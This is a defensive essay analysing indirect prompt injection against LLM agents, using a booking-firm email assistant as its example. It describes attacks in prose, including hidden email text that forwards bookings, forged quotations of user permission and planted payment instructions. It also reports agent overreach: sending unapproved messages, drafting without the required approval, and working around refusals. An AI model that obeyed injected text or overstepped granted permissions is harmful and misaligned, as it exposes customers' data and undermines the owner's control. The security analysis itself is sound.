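The wording of a message also isn't enough to determine whether acting on it violates security. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the two emails in each pair differing by one clause. One version claimed that somebody had already authorised the assistant to reply, and the other said that an automated reply would be fine. Two filters trained to detect prompt injection distinguished the versions about as well as chance. Whether the assistant should reply depended on whether the user had asked it to answer messages or only to summarise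 them, and that information wasn't in the email.

### A program with two masters

Programmers encountered this problem decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. One user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

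Every simple fix would have blocked something legitimate or missed something dangerous. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some might have had legitimate access to the compiler's own directory. A list of sensitive files would have needed an update whenever somebody added a sensitive file. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and could not indicate which one it was using when it wrote to a file. Hardy favoured using a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. If users have to supply a capability for the output file, they can't direct the compiler to a file they have no right to change.

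The booking assistant also has the owner's access while acting partly on customers' words. Siu and colleagues therefore call indirect prompt injection the agent version of the confused deputy problem.

David C passes on a simple rule for keeping the two kinds of authority apart. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. During a task that involves an email from a customer called Maria, the booking firm's assistant could then read only Maria's booking. This works well for reading, but Maria has no right to edit the firm's calendar, so a strict version of the rule would stop the assistant from moving her appointment. The firm still has to decide what changes customers may make through the assistant.

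### The four properties

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a definition of a security violation that takes an action's circumstances into account. The paper calls these circumstances the execution context, C_t, where t is the current step of the task. The context has six parts.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the booking firm |
|---|---|---|
| p | The user's prompt | "Answer this week's booking questions" |
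| Tr_{t−1} | The trajectory: all earlier actions in the task and their results | A mail search, the messages it found, a look at the booking records |
| M_t | Memory, including the developer's standing instructions | The instructions, and any saved notes |
| E_t | The state of the outside systems | The mailbox, calendar and records as they are now |
| S_auth,t | The authenticated sources, whose instructions count | The owner, while logged in |
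| G = (S, R) | All sources S, and the set R of permitted pairs; a pair (s, s′) in R means that s may access or influence s′ | A pair that lets Maria's booking details go to Maria |

An action is secure if it has four properties in this context. Siu and colleagues illustrate them with a cooking assistant.

- Task alignment: the assistant is pursuing an objective that the user set and that the system allows. If the user asked for ingredients and the assistant has started shopping for pans, this property fails.
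- Action alignment: the individual action serves that objective. Switching on the microphone does not serve a request for recipe suggestions.
- Source authorization: the instructions behind the action came from someone entitled to give them.
- Data isolation: information goes only where the permissions allow. One user's grocery budget must not turn up in an answer to another user.

Checking these properties requires information that no current system can reliably provide. Siu and colleagues therefore define five oracle functions, idealised functions that always return the right answer. These functions specify the information a check would need, whether or not anyone can build such a check.

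- H_p(p) extracts the objective, o_0, from the user's prompt.
- H_Tr(Tr_{t−1}, o_0) is 1 if the steps so far serve the objective, and 0 otherwise.
- H_a(a_t, Tr_{t−1}, o_0) is 1 if the proposed action, a_t, serves the objective, and 0 otherwise.
- I returns the set X of inputs that acted as instructions for the action. It works from the action, the model, the memory, the prompt and the trajectory.
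- L(x) returns the sources of an input x.

The combined definition, where "⇔" means "if and only if", is:

```
secure(a_t, C_t) ⇔
      o_0 ∈ O  and  H_Tr(Tr_{t-1}, o_0) = 1            (task alignment)
 and  H_a(a_t, Tr_{t-1}, o_0) = 1                      (action alignment)
 and  for every x in X and every s in L(x):
      s ∈ S_auth,t  or  H_a(a_t, Tr_{t-1}, o_0) = 1    (source authorization)
 and  for every s in L(x) and every s' in D:
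      (s, s') ∈ R                                      (data isolation)
```

O is the set of objectives that the assistant may ever pursue. It excludes making a weapon, for example. In the last condition, x is the information in the tool call and D is the set of its destinations.

The "or" in the source-authorization condition covers cases in which a user relies on outside content. If the user says "follow this recipe", the line "bake at 350°F" comes from an unauthenticated website, but baking serves the user's objective, so the condition holds. Similarly, an action counts as the result of an indirect prompt injection if at least one source of its instructions is unauthenticated and the action does not serve the user's objective (H_a = 0).

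Siu and colleagues count any input that caused an action as an instruction, whatever its grammar, so even a customer's polite question can be one. This avoids arguments about wording but makes the definition depend on I, and they acknowledge that tracing an action to its causes inside a language model is an open research problem. They arrived at the four properties by sorting the attacks in 87 papers and don't claim that the list is complete.

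### Three emails

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to answer this week's booking questions. Maria has asked what time her appointment is, and another customer, Tom, is booked for Saturday. The assistant could send any of these three emails.

| Property | Tell Maria the time of her appointment | Forward the week's bookings to an unknown address, as hidden text in an email directs | Tell Maria the time, and add that Tom has Saturday's slot and can be reached on his mobile number |
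|---|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | Holds | Can still hold, because it covers only the steps before this one | Holds |
| Action alignment | Holds | Fails | Debatable |
| Source authorization | Holds, but only through the "or" | Fails | Holds if action alignment does |
| Data isolation | Holds, if Maria may see her own booking | Fails | Fails |
| Result | Secure | Violation by indirect prompt injection | Violation, with no attacker |

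The definition gives sensible results in all three cases. Maria's question is an unauthenticated instruction, but answering it does what the owner asked. The forwarded bookings fail three conditions, so a defence could catch them even if two of its checks were poor.

The email about Tom would be the easiest to miss, because nobody attacked the assistant and most of the message is what the owner wanted. H_a gives one judgement for the whole email, and a judge who considers it as a reply to Maria could reasonably return 1. Only data isolation clearly rules the email out, and only if someone has decided that Tom's details may not go to Maria.

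### The payment method

Siu and colleagues use another example to show why source authorization matters in its own right. A user tells the cooking assistant to order ingredients for dinner. The recipe page contains an instruction to use the payment method ending in 9876, and the assistant follows it. They judge that both the trajectory and the purchase serve the user's objective, so H_Tr and H_a are both 1. They still call the purchase a violation, because only the user should choose how to pay.

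The paper's formula gives a different result. The website is not an authenticated source, but the source-authorization condition also accepts any action with H_a = 1. H_a has already been set to 1 for this purchase, so the purchase passes.

Removing the source-authorization condition from the formula would not change the result for any action. The action-alignment condition already requires H_a = 1, and H_a = 1 also satisfies the source-authorization condition because of its "or". In logic, "A and (B or A)" is equivalent to "A".

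The rest of the paper doesn't resolve the conflict. When Siu and colleagues introduce source authorization, they state it without the "or", so an instruction from any unauthenticated source is a violation. Next to the formula, they explain that they added the "or" to allow delegation to outside content, but they also write that each property is individually necessary. The payment line doesn't count as an injection under their definition, because H_a is 1.

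Data isolation could catch the purchase if R did not permit information to pass from the recipe website to the shop, but this would also block the ingredient list, which takes the same path. To block only the purchase, R would have to treat the payment field and the ingredient field as separate destinations.

### What a repair would cost

The simplest fix is to delete the "or". The payment line then fails, and so do the oven temperature and Maria's question. Siu and colleagues moved in this direction in their July paper, which defines indirect prompt injection as a violation of source authorization alone.

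*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how much less an agent can do when it distrusts all outside instructions. Each of its 60 tasks requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. With no attack and no defence, an agent based on GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks. With one widely used filter that blocks suspected injections, it completed none. The filter also cut the success rate of attacks from 38% to below 1%, but this is easy to achieve when the agent completes no tasks. Because every task contains a helpful instruction, these results exaggerate the loss for an assistant that seldom needs one, though the booking assistant needs one in nearly every task.

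Another fix is to set H_a to 0 for the payment, on the grounds that paying by a method the website chose does not serve the user. This catches the attack without flagging the recipe. But whoever judges usefulness must then also decide who was entitled to choose. In practice, the judge would probably be another language model that reads the attacker's text.

The best fix is to ask who may settle each decision, rather than who may give instructions in general. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) define indirect prompt injection as outside content that tries to influence a decision its source has no authority to determine. In their example, an agent handles a dispute about a damaged item, and the user has told it that the order record determines the refund. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer submits evidence claiming $1,074.99. The buyer may describe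 the damage but may not set the amount. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues classify a lie about the damage as misinformation, which has to be detected by other means.

With this idea, the source-authorization condition could become:

```
for every decision d in a_t and every source s that settled d:  (s, d) ∈ A
```

Here, A is a list of which sources may determine which decisions. For example, a recipe website may determine the oven temperature and the ingredients but not the payment method. This list makes the "or" unnecessary.

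This version also covers attacks that contain no instruction. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues tested attacks that used different arguments to cause the same harm, including false statements about the rules or the current facts. A defence that detects and removes injections reduced the success rate to 2.4% for attacks that stated a goal, but attacks that misstated the facts still succeeded 12.1% of the time. A defence that checks each tool call against a policy hardly helped, lowering the success rate from 17.0% to 15.4%. The agent was supposed to issue a refund, and the attack changed only the amount.

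The drawback is that someone has to write A, which even experts find difficult. Two people independently reviewed 111 draft cases for the study, all designed to make the authority explicit. They agreed 85% of the time on whether the user's request settled the disputed decision against the attacker, compared with 93% and 98% on the study's other two conditions. A booking firm that has never written down who decides what can expect more disagreement.

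Software can write part of the list. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes a system in which a planning model sees only the user's request and the available tools, so hostile content can't reach it. For each sensitive value in a later tool call, the planner declares which tool it must come from. For example, a flight code has to come from the flight search, so the system blocks a code planted in a hotel listing. In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the system reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1%, and the agent still completed 76% of its tasks.

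However, Wang and colleagues exclude requests to do what an email says and attacks inside the source meant to supply the value. The booking assistant's main job involves both. Maria's and Tom's messages come from the same mail search, so naming the tool does not specify whose booking each of them may change. The firm has to write that part of the list itself, and it could start like this.

| Decision | Who or what may settle it |
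|---|---|
| Which day a customer would prefer | That customer |
| Whether the day is free | The calendar |
| Where a reply goes | The booking record, or the owner |
| Whether the firm owes a refund, and how much | The firm's written terms, or the owner |
| Whether an event disappears from the calendar | The owner |

### What the firm still has to decide

The framework identifies the information a team needs but does not supply it. The firm has to specify who belongs in S_auth,t, which pairs belong in R, and what objective H_p should find in a loosely worded request.

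The owner is an authenticated source while logged in. An employee who emails the owner's assistant from home might be one too, if the application can verify the address. Siu and colleagues treat the cooking assistant's pantry database as authenticated, but the firm's booking records are harder to classify because they include customers' free text. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out that marking a source as trusted does not authorise every instruction in it. The firm should treat the free text as coming from the customer, wherever the application stores it.

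It should treat quotations in the same way. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model write emails to an assistant whose user had not authorised it to send anything. The original emails made the assistant reply in only 0.67% of cases. When the attacking model could revise its emails after each failure, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. It most often invented an earlier message from the user and quoted it in the email, and the assistant accepted the quotation as the user's permission. For the booking firm, the customer is the source of everything in the customer's email, including any words it attributes to the owner.

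The permitted flows in R are hard to specify for actual customers. Maria may see her own booking, but if she asks for Saturday at ten and hears that the slot is taken, she learns that someone else has it, though not who. A man who asks about his wife's appointment may be driving her there, or may be the estranged partner she is avoiding. R also can't express conditions, such as letting the accountant see payments at the end of the quarter but not phone numbers, because each pair is either permitted or not. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian instead use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting.

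The definition can fail when the owner's request is vague. If the owner says "deal with my inbox", almost anything a customer asks for could serve that objective. H_a is then 1 for nearly every action, and the "or" in the definition allows the assistant to follow a stranger's instructions. A broad reading can also cause harm without an attacker. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi reports that under the new version, the model should check with people when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection.

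Models often exceed the user's limits when those limits are unstated. In 300 simulated cases by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, a user delegated one kind of action, and a sender then asked for something outside it. Three leading models of early 2026 carried out between 30% and 36% of these requests. After the models saw a few ordinary requests from the same sender, the rate fell to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4.

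Stating an explicit limit worked better. In another 100 cases, a colleague's email asked for a task the user had delegated and also for a message to an outsider that the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the unapproved message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had stated that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. This suggests that stating a limit clearly reduces overreach, but none of the emails was an attack, so the results don't show whether it would stop someone who forges the user's approval.

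The owner should therefore decide in advance what "deal with my inbox" means. It could mean that the assistant answers questions about the sender's own booking, proposes date changes, and lists everything else for the owner.

### Three requirements

These decisions lead to three requirements for the booking assistant.

- R1: Text from outsiders shall not cause the assistant to send mail to a new recipient without the owner's confirmation.
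- R2: One customer's data shall never reach another customer.
- R3: The assistant shall delete calendar events only at the owner's request.

R1 comes from the decision list's row on where a reply goes. A new recipient is anyone whose address is in neither the relevant booking record nor the owner's request. The word "cause" raises the problem of the oracle I, since nobody can reliably tell which text led the model to take an action. The application can avoid the question by treating any outsider's text that a task has loaded as a possible cause of every later email. The owner will then have to confirm some harmless messages, such as the first reply to a new customer.

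Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a reason for leaving this decision to the owner. Suppose a customer writes that the owner has agreed to send a copy of the booking to a new address. The assistant sees the same text whether the claim is true or false. If it complies with probability q, it carries out the attack with probability q when the claim is false, and blocks a legitimate request with probability 1 − q when the claim is true. No value of q makes both probabilities small. The argument applies only when the assistant can't check the claim, and asking the owner is a way to check it. In the AgentDyn tests, Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask for confirmation, so those results don't show how well a defence with R1 would work.

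R2 comes from data isolation. It applies whether or not there is an attacker, so it covers the email about Tom's mobile number as well as a theft. It also covers every route, including a shared calendar event. The firm has to define whose data a booking contains. If a couple books together, the record can name both of them as entitled to see it. Saying only that a slot is taken should not count as disclosing another customer's data, or the assistant could never tell a customer that a date is unavailable. R2 protects customers only from one another, and R1 covers only email, so a stranger could still receive the bookings through a web address. The firm has to block that route with its rule against opening web pages during booking tasks.

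R3 comes from the last row of the decision list. It matters most after a vague request such as "deal with my inbox", because obeying an email that asks the assistant to cancel Saturday's appointments could seem to be part of that request. R3 also covers the loss of availability, which Siu and colleagues leave aside. When a customer cancels, R3 lets the assistant propose deleting the event, but the event stays until the owner approves the proposal or asks for the deletion. The firm must also decide how to treat a change of date, because some calendar tools move an event by deleting it and creating another. R3 should allow this only if the same booking reappears on the new date. Otherwise, a message that interrupts the assistant halfway through could remove an appointment that nobody had cancelled.

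## Asking users and the people they write to

The three requirements for the booking assistant depend on decisions that engineers can't make alone, such as whether a husband may learn the time of his wife's appointment and which replies the owner wants to see before they go out. The team can ask the owner, but recent studies suggest that the answers depend heavily on the form of the question, and that people often approve actions they never requested. These decisions also affect customers, who never agreed to let an assistant read their messages.

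### Turning contextual integrity into interview questions

Asking the owner whether customers' data is private doesn't help much, because the owner will say yes and the assistant will still have to tell a customer when her appointment is. Contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information should follow the norms of its setting, avoids this problem. For example, patients expect a doctor to send their test results to a specialist but not to their employer, though the results are equally sensitive in both cases.

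The theory describes a flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms of the transfer, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. The terms could be that the recipient asked for the information, that the subject agreed, or that the recipient will keep it confidential.

The parameters work well as an interview guide. The interviewer starts with a flow that everyone accepts and changes one parameter at a time, so the team knows which change altered the answer. For the booking firm, the interviewer could start with Maria asking about her appointment from the address in her booking record and the assistant emailing her the time.

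| What changes | Question for the owner | Question for a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Maria's husband asks for the time. May the assistant tell him? | Would you be comfortable if the firm's assistant told your partner when you are coming? |
| Subject | Maria asks when Tom is coming. May the assistant tell her? | Would you be comfortable if it told another customer when you are coming? |
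| Type of information | May the reply also mention Maria's unpaid bill? | Would you want your bill in the same email as your appointment? |
| Sender | Would you write this reply yourself, or may the assistant send it without you? | Does it matter to you whether a person or an assistant sends this? |
| Terms | The request comes from an address that is not in Maria's record. May the assistant answer? | How should the firm check that a request really comes from you? |

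Some answers will depend on facts that the assistant can't check. An owner might say that the assistant may tell Maria's husband the time of her appointment if he is driving her there, but anyone can claim to be her husband and to be driving. The team has to replace this condition with one that the application can verify, such as whether Maria has named him in her booking record.

The interview also needs questions about actions, such as who may delete Saturday's appointments. The five parameters of contextual integrity describe flows of information, so they do not cover these questions.

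### What people share when an agent asks

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested how well people answer questions about specific data flows. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant and to answer 20 permission questions each. In each question, the assistant had a task, such as booking a flight, and asked to share certain data with a certain tool. Participants could allow or refuse the sharing of each piece of data, either this once or always. In five of the 20 questions, the researchers had added data that the task did not need. Every question included a warning that the agent or its tools might collect too much data.

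Still, 97% of participants shared unnecessary data at least once, and none made the choice the researchers considered appropriate for every item. Participants also withheld necessary data, but some of those refusals look deliberate. For instance, they withheld social security numbers in about 46% of the cases where the task required one. The mistakes were more obvious with data that sounded harmless. Participants unnecessarily shared the name of an online workspace in about 89% of cases, perhaps because they couldn't tell whether the task needed it.

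Participants' answers depended on what they believed the task required. They refused to share unnecessary data 62.5% of the time when they recognised it as unnecessary, but shared it about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary. The booking firm's owner would have the same difficulty with a request to look up the whole week's bookings to answer Maria, which sounds reasonable to anyone who doesn't know that one record would be enough. The team should therefore work out which data each task needs, and ask the owner only whether a necessary flow is acceptable.

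### Predicted permissions as a security rule

Answering 20 questions is tedious, and a working assistant would raise many more. Wu and colleagues therefore built a system to predict each person's answers. They gave a language model the person's earlier decisions, age group, education and attitudes to privacy, along with predictions from a second program that looks for people with similar answers. The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Without any of the person's earlier decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%, and decisions from one to four earlier questions raised this to 77.7%.

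These figures are less impressive than they sound, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test data were permissions to share. A program that always granted permission would have been right 69% of the time, slightly more often than the model without history. The model was still more cautious, since it wrongly granted about 31% of the requests that people had refused, rather than all of them.

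With full history, the model still wrongly granted 15.2% of the 2,319 refused requests in the test data, so it would have shared data about 350 times after the person had said never to share it. When Wu and colleagues kept only the model's most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those predictions covered only about a quarter of the requests. Accuracy also varied between people, averaging about 70% for the fifth of users whom the model predicted worst.

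An accuracy of 85% is too low for a security rule, and a higher average would not be enough. The average describes ordinary requests, but an attacker can look for the kinds of request that the model wrongly grants and send only those. The score also measures agreement with people's choices, which were often too generous. The researchers tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers and left out those in which people wanted to decide again next time, which made up more than half of all answers in the study.

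The predictions could still save the owner some work during set-up by suggesting answers that the owner could correct. Wu and colleagues present the model as a first exploration and expect users to keep making the uncertain decisions themselves. A prediction should never override a prohibition such as R2, which keeps one customer's data from reaching another customer.

### Who speaks for the customers

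The owner's preferences cover only part of the problem, because most of the personal details in the mailbox belong to correspondents. A correspondent is anyone, other than the user, whose messages or personal details the assistant can read. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were designed around one person but affected others. It distinguishes a principal, whose goals and instructions the assistant is supposed to serve, from a non-user, who never operates the assistant but is affected by what it reads or does. The booking firm's customers are non-users. They can't see the assistant's settings, and many will not know it exists.

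A single mailbox can affect many people. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an AI imitation of one person, built from that person's message archive. The archive involved 2,949 friends, colleagues and partners who had not explicitly consented. Removing their names gave them some protection but also limited what the system could recall. A booking assistant can't remove names, because it has to know whose appointment to move.

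Even if everyone who writes to the firm consented, their consent would not cover the people they write about. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025), a legal analysis of a proposed EU regulation, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who have both allowed their email provider to analyse their messages. When Alice writes to Bob about Carol, the provider learns a good deal about Carol, who has not consented. The European Data Protection Supervisor had recommended a provision that analysis based on users' consent must not harm the rights of people in Carol's position. The booking firm gets such a message whenever a customer writes that a sister is ill and needs another date.

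*It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether the owner can guess what customers would accept. Each of the 169 participants had one role throughout, as the sender of some private information, its subject or its recipient, and people in different roles answered questions about the same messages. For half of the participants, the sender wrote the message personally, and for the others, the sender's AI agent sent it automatically.

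The study used 60 scenarios in which sharing the information would normally violate privacy norms, and each participant judged about ten. In one scenario, a person tells a mutual friend about the new daily routine of a survivor of partner violence. For each scenario, a language model wrote nine versions of the message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. The least revealing version mentioned only that a friend was settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing one named the survivor, Emily, and gave the park where she jogs each morning. Participants marked each version as acceptable or not, which produced 1,650 sets of nine answers.

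In 72% of the sets, participants accepted some versions and rejected others, so a rule that allows or forbids the whole topic would have misrepresented their answers. On average, two participants with the same scenario, role and type of sender agreed on only 59% of the versions. Even the same person's answers matched only 64% of the time from one scenario to another.

When the information was about someone else, senders and subjects reacted similarly, on average, to added names and other identifying details, and neither role was more accepting overall. An owner might therefore be able to judge what the average customer would accept, but individuals disagreed so much that the owner could still be wrong about a particular customer. The booking firm's owner also saves time whenever the assistant shares something without asking, whereas the senders in the study had no business to run. Guo and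 colleagues argue that an agent's user should not be the sole authority when the information belongs to another person, especially when the stakes are high.

People became less tolerant of identifying details when an AI agent sent the message, but they did not reject agents' messages in general. For messages about somebody else, recipients accepted fully identifying versions about 13 to 15 percentage points less often when an agent sent them, and detailed versions that identified nobody about 14 to 16 points more often. The booking firm's assistant could therefore tell Maria that somebody has taken Saturday's slot without saying who.

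Guo and colleagues studied messages that an agent sends, not whether customers mind an assistant reading their mail, so the firm has to ask some customers about that. It should include customers who have reasons to be careful, because an owner is unlikely to think of someone hiding from a former partner. Preferences vary so much that the firm also needs to let each customer choose stricter treatment than the default. For example, the booking form could let customers ask that nobody else be told about the appointment, and ordinary code can enforce that choice.

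A customer may also not want the assistant to read their messages at all. *Who are you?* proposes that messaging platforms notify the other party, let them refuse access to a particular conversation, and let them withdraw access later. The booking firm doesn't control its customers' mail services, but its application can withhold messages from the assistant when they come from the address of someone who has refused, and the firm's owner can answer those by hand. This would not protect Carol, whose details arrive in somebody else's email. The firm can protect her only by limiting what the assistant does with any message, as its rule against storing anything from customers' mail already does.

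### Rules written in advance

When someone does have authority over a decision, it is natural to record it as a standing rule. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether such rules help. Yan analysed answers from 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass or announcing the trip publicly.

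The study had three groups. The first approved or refused every action. For the second, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, allowed eight and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group set four rules before the day began, on spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each category, they chose to allow such actions, be asked each time or never permit them. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the four categories and ran automatically.

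| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of approval requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the reviewing model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups let most of the required actions through. Rules reduced the number of approval requests but did not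 reliably save time in such a short session.

The rules protected people poorly because most of them left each decision to the participant. The 35 participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They faced 245 overreach actions. The "never" rules blocked 31, the "allow" rules let 15 through, and the "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 by hand. Those approvals accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group.

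Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. All 31 people whose rules made the assistant ask before calling the airport to confirm the flight said yes, and they may have considered the call useful. But even without the airport call, the gap remains. People who had written rules approved the other six overreach actions 61% of the time, compared with 32% for people who decided on each action individually. For requests to read their private messages, the rates were 74% and 35%.

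Yan can't say why writing rules was associated with more approvals. People who had chosen "never" did not see the requests, so those who did may have been more permissive to begin with. That explains at most part of the difference, because the full group, including everyone who chose "never", let 60% of the overreach through. People may also have relaxed once they had set rules, but the study did not test this. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger without them.

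In this simulation, the reviewing model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, along with three that the tasks required. If the application had refused everything the model referred, it would have blocked all the overreach, but also those three useful actions. Instead, the participants decided, and they approved almost half of the overreach. The simulation contained no hostile text that could have misled the model, so this result does not mean that a model should have the final say.

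The simulated assistant proposed all the overreach itself, without an attacker, and each request accurately described the action, including the data, recipient or amount. In a real attack, a hostile email could make the assistant propose something that looked like part of the task, such as sending Maria's confirmation to a "new" address, so the study doesn't measure how often people would approve an attack. Still, people often approved uninvited actions even when the description was accurate, which makes it hard to treat approval as a reliable last defence. The participants faced no real consequences, however, and might have been more careful with their own bank accounts.

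### Approval fatigue

People tend to pay less attention to approval requests as they see more of them. This approval fatigue probably does not explain Yan's main result, because people who wrote rules saw fewer requests than those who approved every action, yet approved more overreach. The sessions also lasted only about 11 minutes on average, whereas the owner of the booking firm would deal with these requests every working day.

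Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied people with longer experience. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 20.6% approved requests by default, and fewer than half said they read requests carefully. One interviewee had stopped caring because the requests were always similar, and another approved them without much thought when in a hurry to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests. Fatigue could explain that figure, but so could most of the requests being reasonable.

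They conclude that repeated approval is not evidence of a stable preference. This is a problem for any system that learns rules from past clicks. If the owner has approved 40 confirmations in a row without reading them, a system that treats those clicks as preferences would learn to stop asking about outgoing mail.

The study covered coding agents, so its results may not all apply to mail assistants. Programmers can often undo an agent's changes, but nobody can recall a sent email. Most respondents (58.9%) would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, but a coding agent seldom needs that access. Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. This instinct is misleading for a mail assistant, because a stranger's instructions reach the model through the messages it reads.

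One interviewee reported that, after they had refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and it was unclear whether the new approach respected the refusals. Similarly, if the booking firm's owner refuses to let the assistant email a list of bookings, the assistant might put the same list in a shared calendar event. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. An interviewer can draw the same distinction by asking, after every "no", which other ways of doing the task the owner would also refuse.

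### What current products let users decide

Users' careful answers help only if the product has settings that can express them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They found that users of these agents often had to choose between constant approval requests and automatic review by a language model, over which they had little control.

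Some settings did less than their names suggested. Claude let users set a tool to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", Claude once created an email draft without asking. When questioned, it said it had inferred permission from the user's request. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote web browser, the researchers found no way to set permissions for that browser, and the agent opened Gmail without asking. These products change quickly, so the booking firm should check how its own assistant behaves under each setting.

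The research proposals were stronger in other ways. Twelve of the 21 made rules easier to write, for example by letting users write them in ordinary language or by predicting them. Twelve enforced the rules without leaving the decision to a language model, and eleven gave the rules a precise mathematical form. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, while most of the commercial products did. The booking firm may need to do this when an employee leaves, or when a customer asks it to stop telling a partner about appointments.

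### Can users state requirements in advance?

These studies could mean that users can't state security requirements in advance, because they don't know what they want until a case arises. Yan's results for private information support this. Both overreach actions in that category were uninvited, and choosing "never" would not have blocked any required action. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and 2 chose "allow". Clear preferences also did not always last. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the simulation that the assistant should never take a particular action, but later chose "ask" for its category. When the assistant then requested permission, participants approved 24 of those actions.

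The other reading is that people could have stated their requirements, but the questions took the wrong form. Yan's four categories were very broad. "Send or publish information" covered both replying to a dinner host and announcing a trip to the public, and no single rule suits both. Before writing any rules, participants had judged two examples from each category. In 66 of 140 cases they answered the two differently, and in 53 of those they then chose "ask" as the rule. "Ask" is a sensible choice for someone who wants one of the two actions but not the other. This reading could explain even the results for private information, since participants did not know which requests were coming and may have wanted to keep the option of saying yes.

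People seem more willing to give a firm answer when the question is specific. When Wu and colleagues asked about a particular piece of data and a particular tool, participants chose "always" or "never" about 44% of the time, compared with 19% of the rules in Yan's study. The two studies differed in many other ways, so this is only suggestive. Salerno and colleagues also asked about something concrete, and more than half of their respondents said they would never give an agent full administrative control of their computer.

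The evidence partly favours the second reading. Broad questions explain many of the "ask" rules, and narrower ones would probably have produced more decisions, though not all of those decisions would have been good. Wu and colleagues asked specific questions, and participants still shared data that the task didn't need. When Yan's participants had answered "allow" or "never" for both examples in a category, they turned that answer into a rule in only 11 of 22 cases. Nobody has yet given comparable groups the same tasks with broad and narrow rules. Yan lists this comparison as future work.

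The booking firm can ask its owner and customers specific questions to learn what they want, then have the team propose the rules. The table starts with Yan's broad categories and shows how narrower questions could replace an "ask" rule.

| Broad question | Narrower question | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| May the assistant send mail? | May it confirm a date, in fixed wording, to the address in the booking record? | Allow |
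| | May it write to an address that appears in no record? | Ask, and show the address and the full message |
| May it access private information? | May it open the record of the customer who wrote? | Allow |
| | May it open the records of customers who have not written? | Never |
| May it delete things? | May it delete an appointment when the customer cancels? | Ask |
| | May it delete an appointment because someone else says the customer has cancelled? | Never |

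Yan suggests showing people examples of what a rule would send them for approval, and estimating how often it would do so, before they choose it. The team could apply the proposed rules to the firm's mail from the past month and count the approval requests. If there are 30 a day, the owner will probably stop reading them, and the team should look for more cases that it can safely allow or forbid. Yan also proposes that the assistant suggest narrower rules after repeated approvals, such as allowing messages to a recipient whom the owner has approved many times. Because of the fatigue that Salerno and colleagues found, the owner should confirm each suggestion separately, at a quiet moment, after seeing examples of the messages it would let through.

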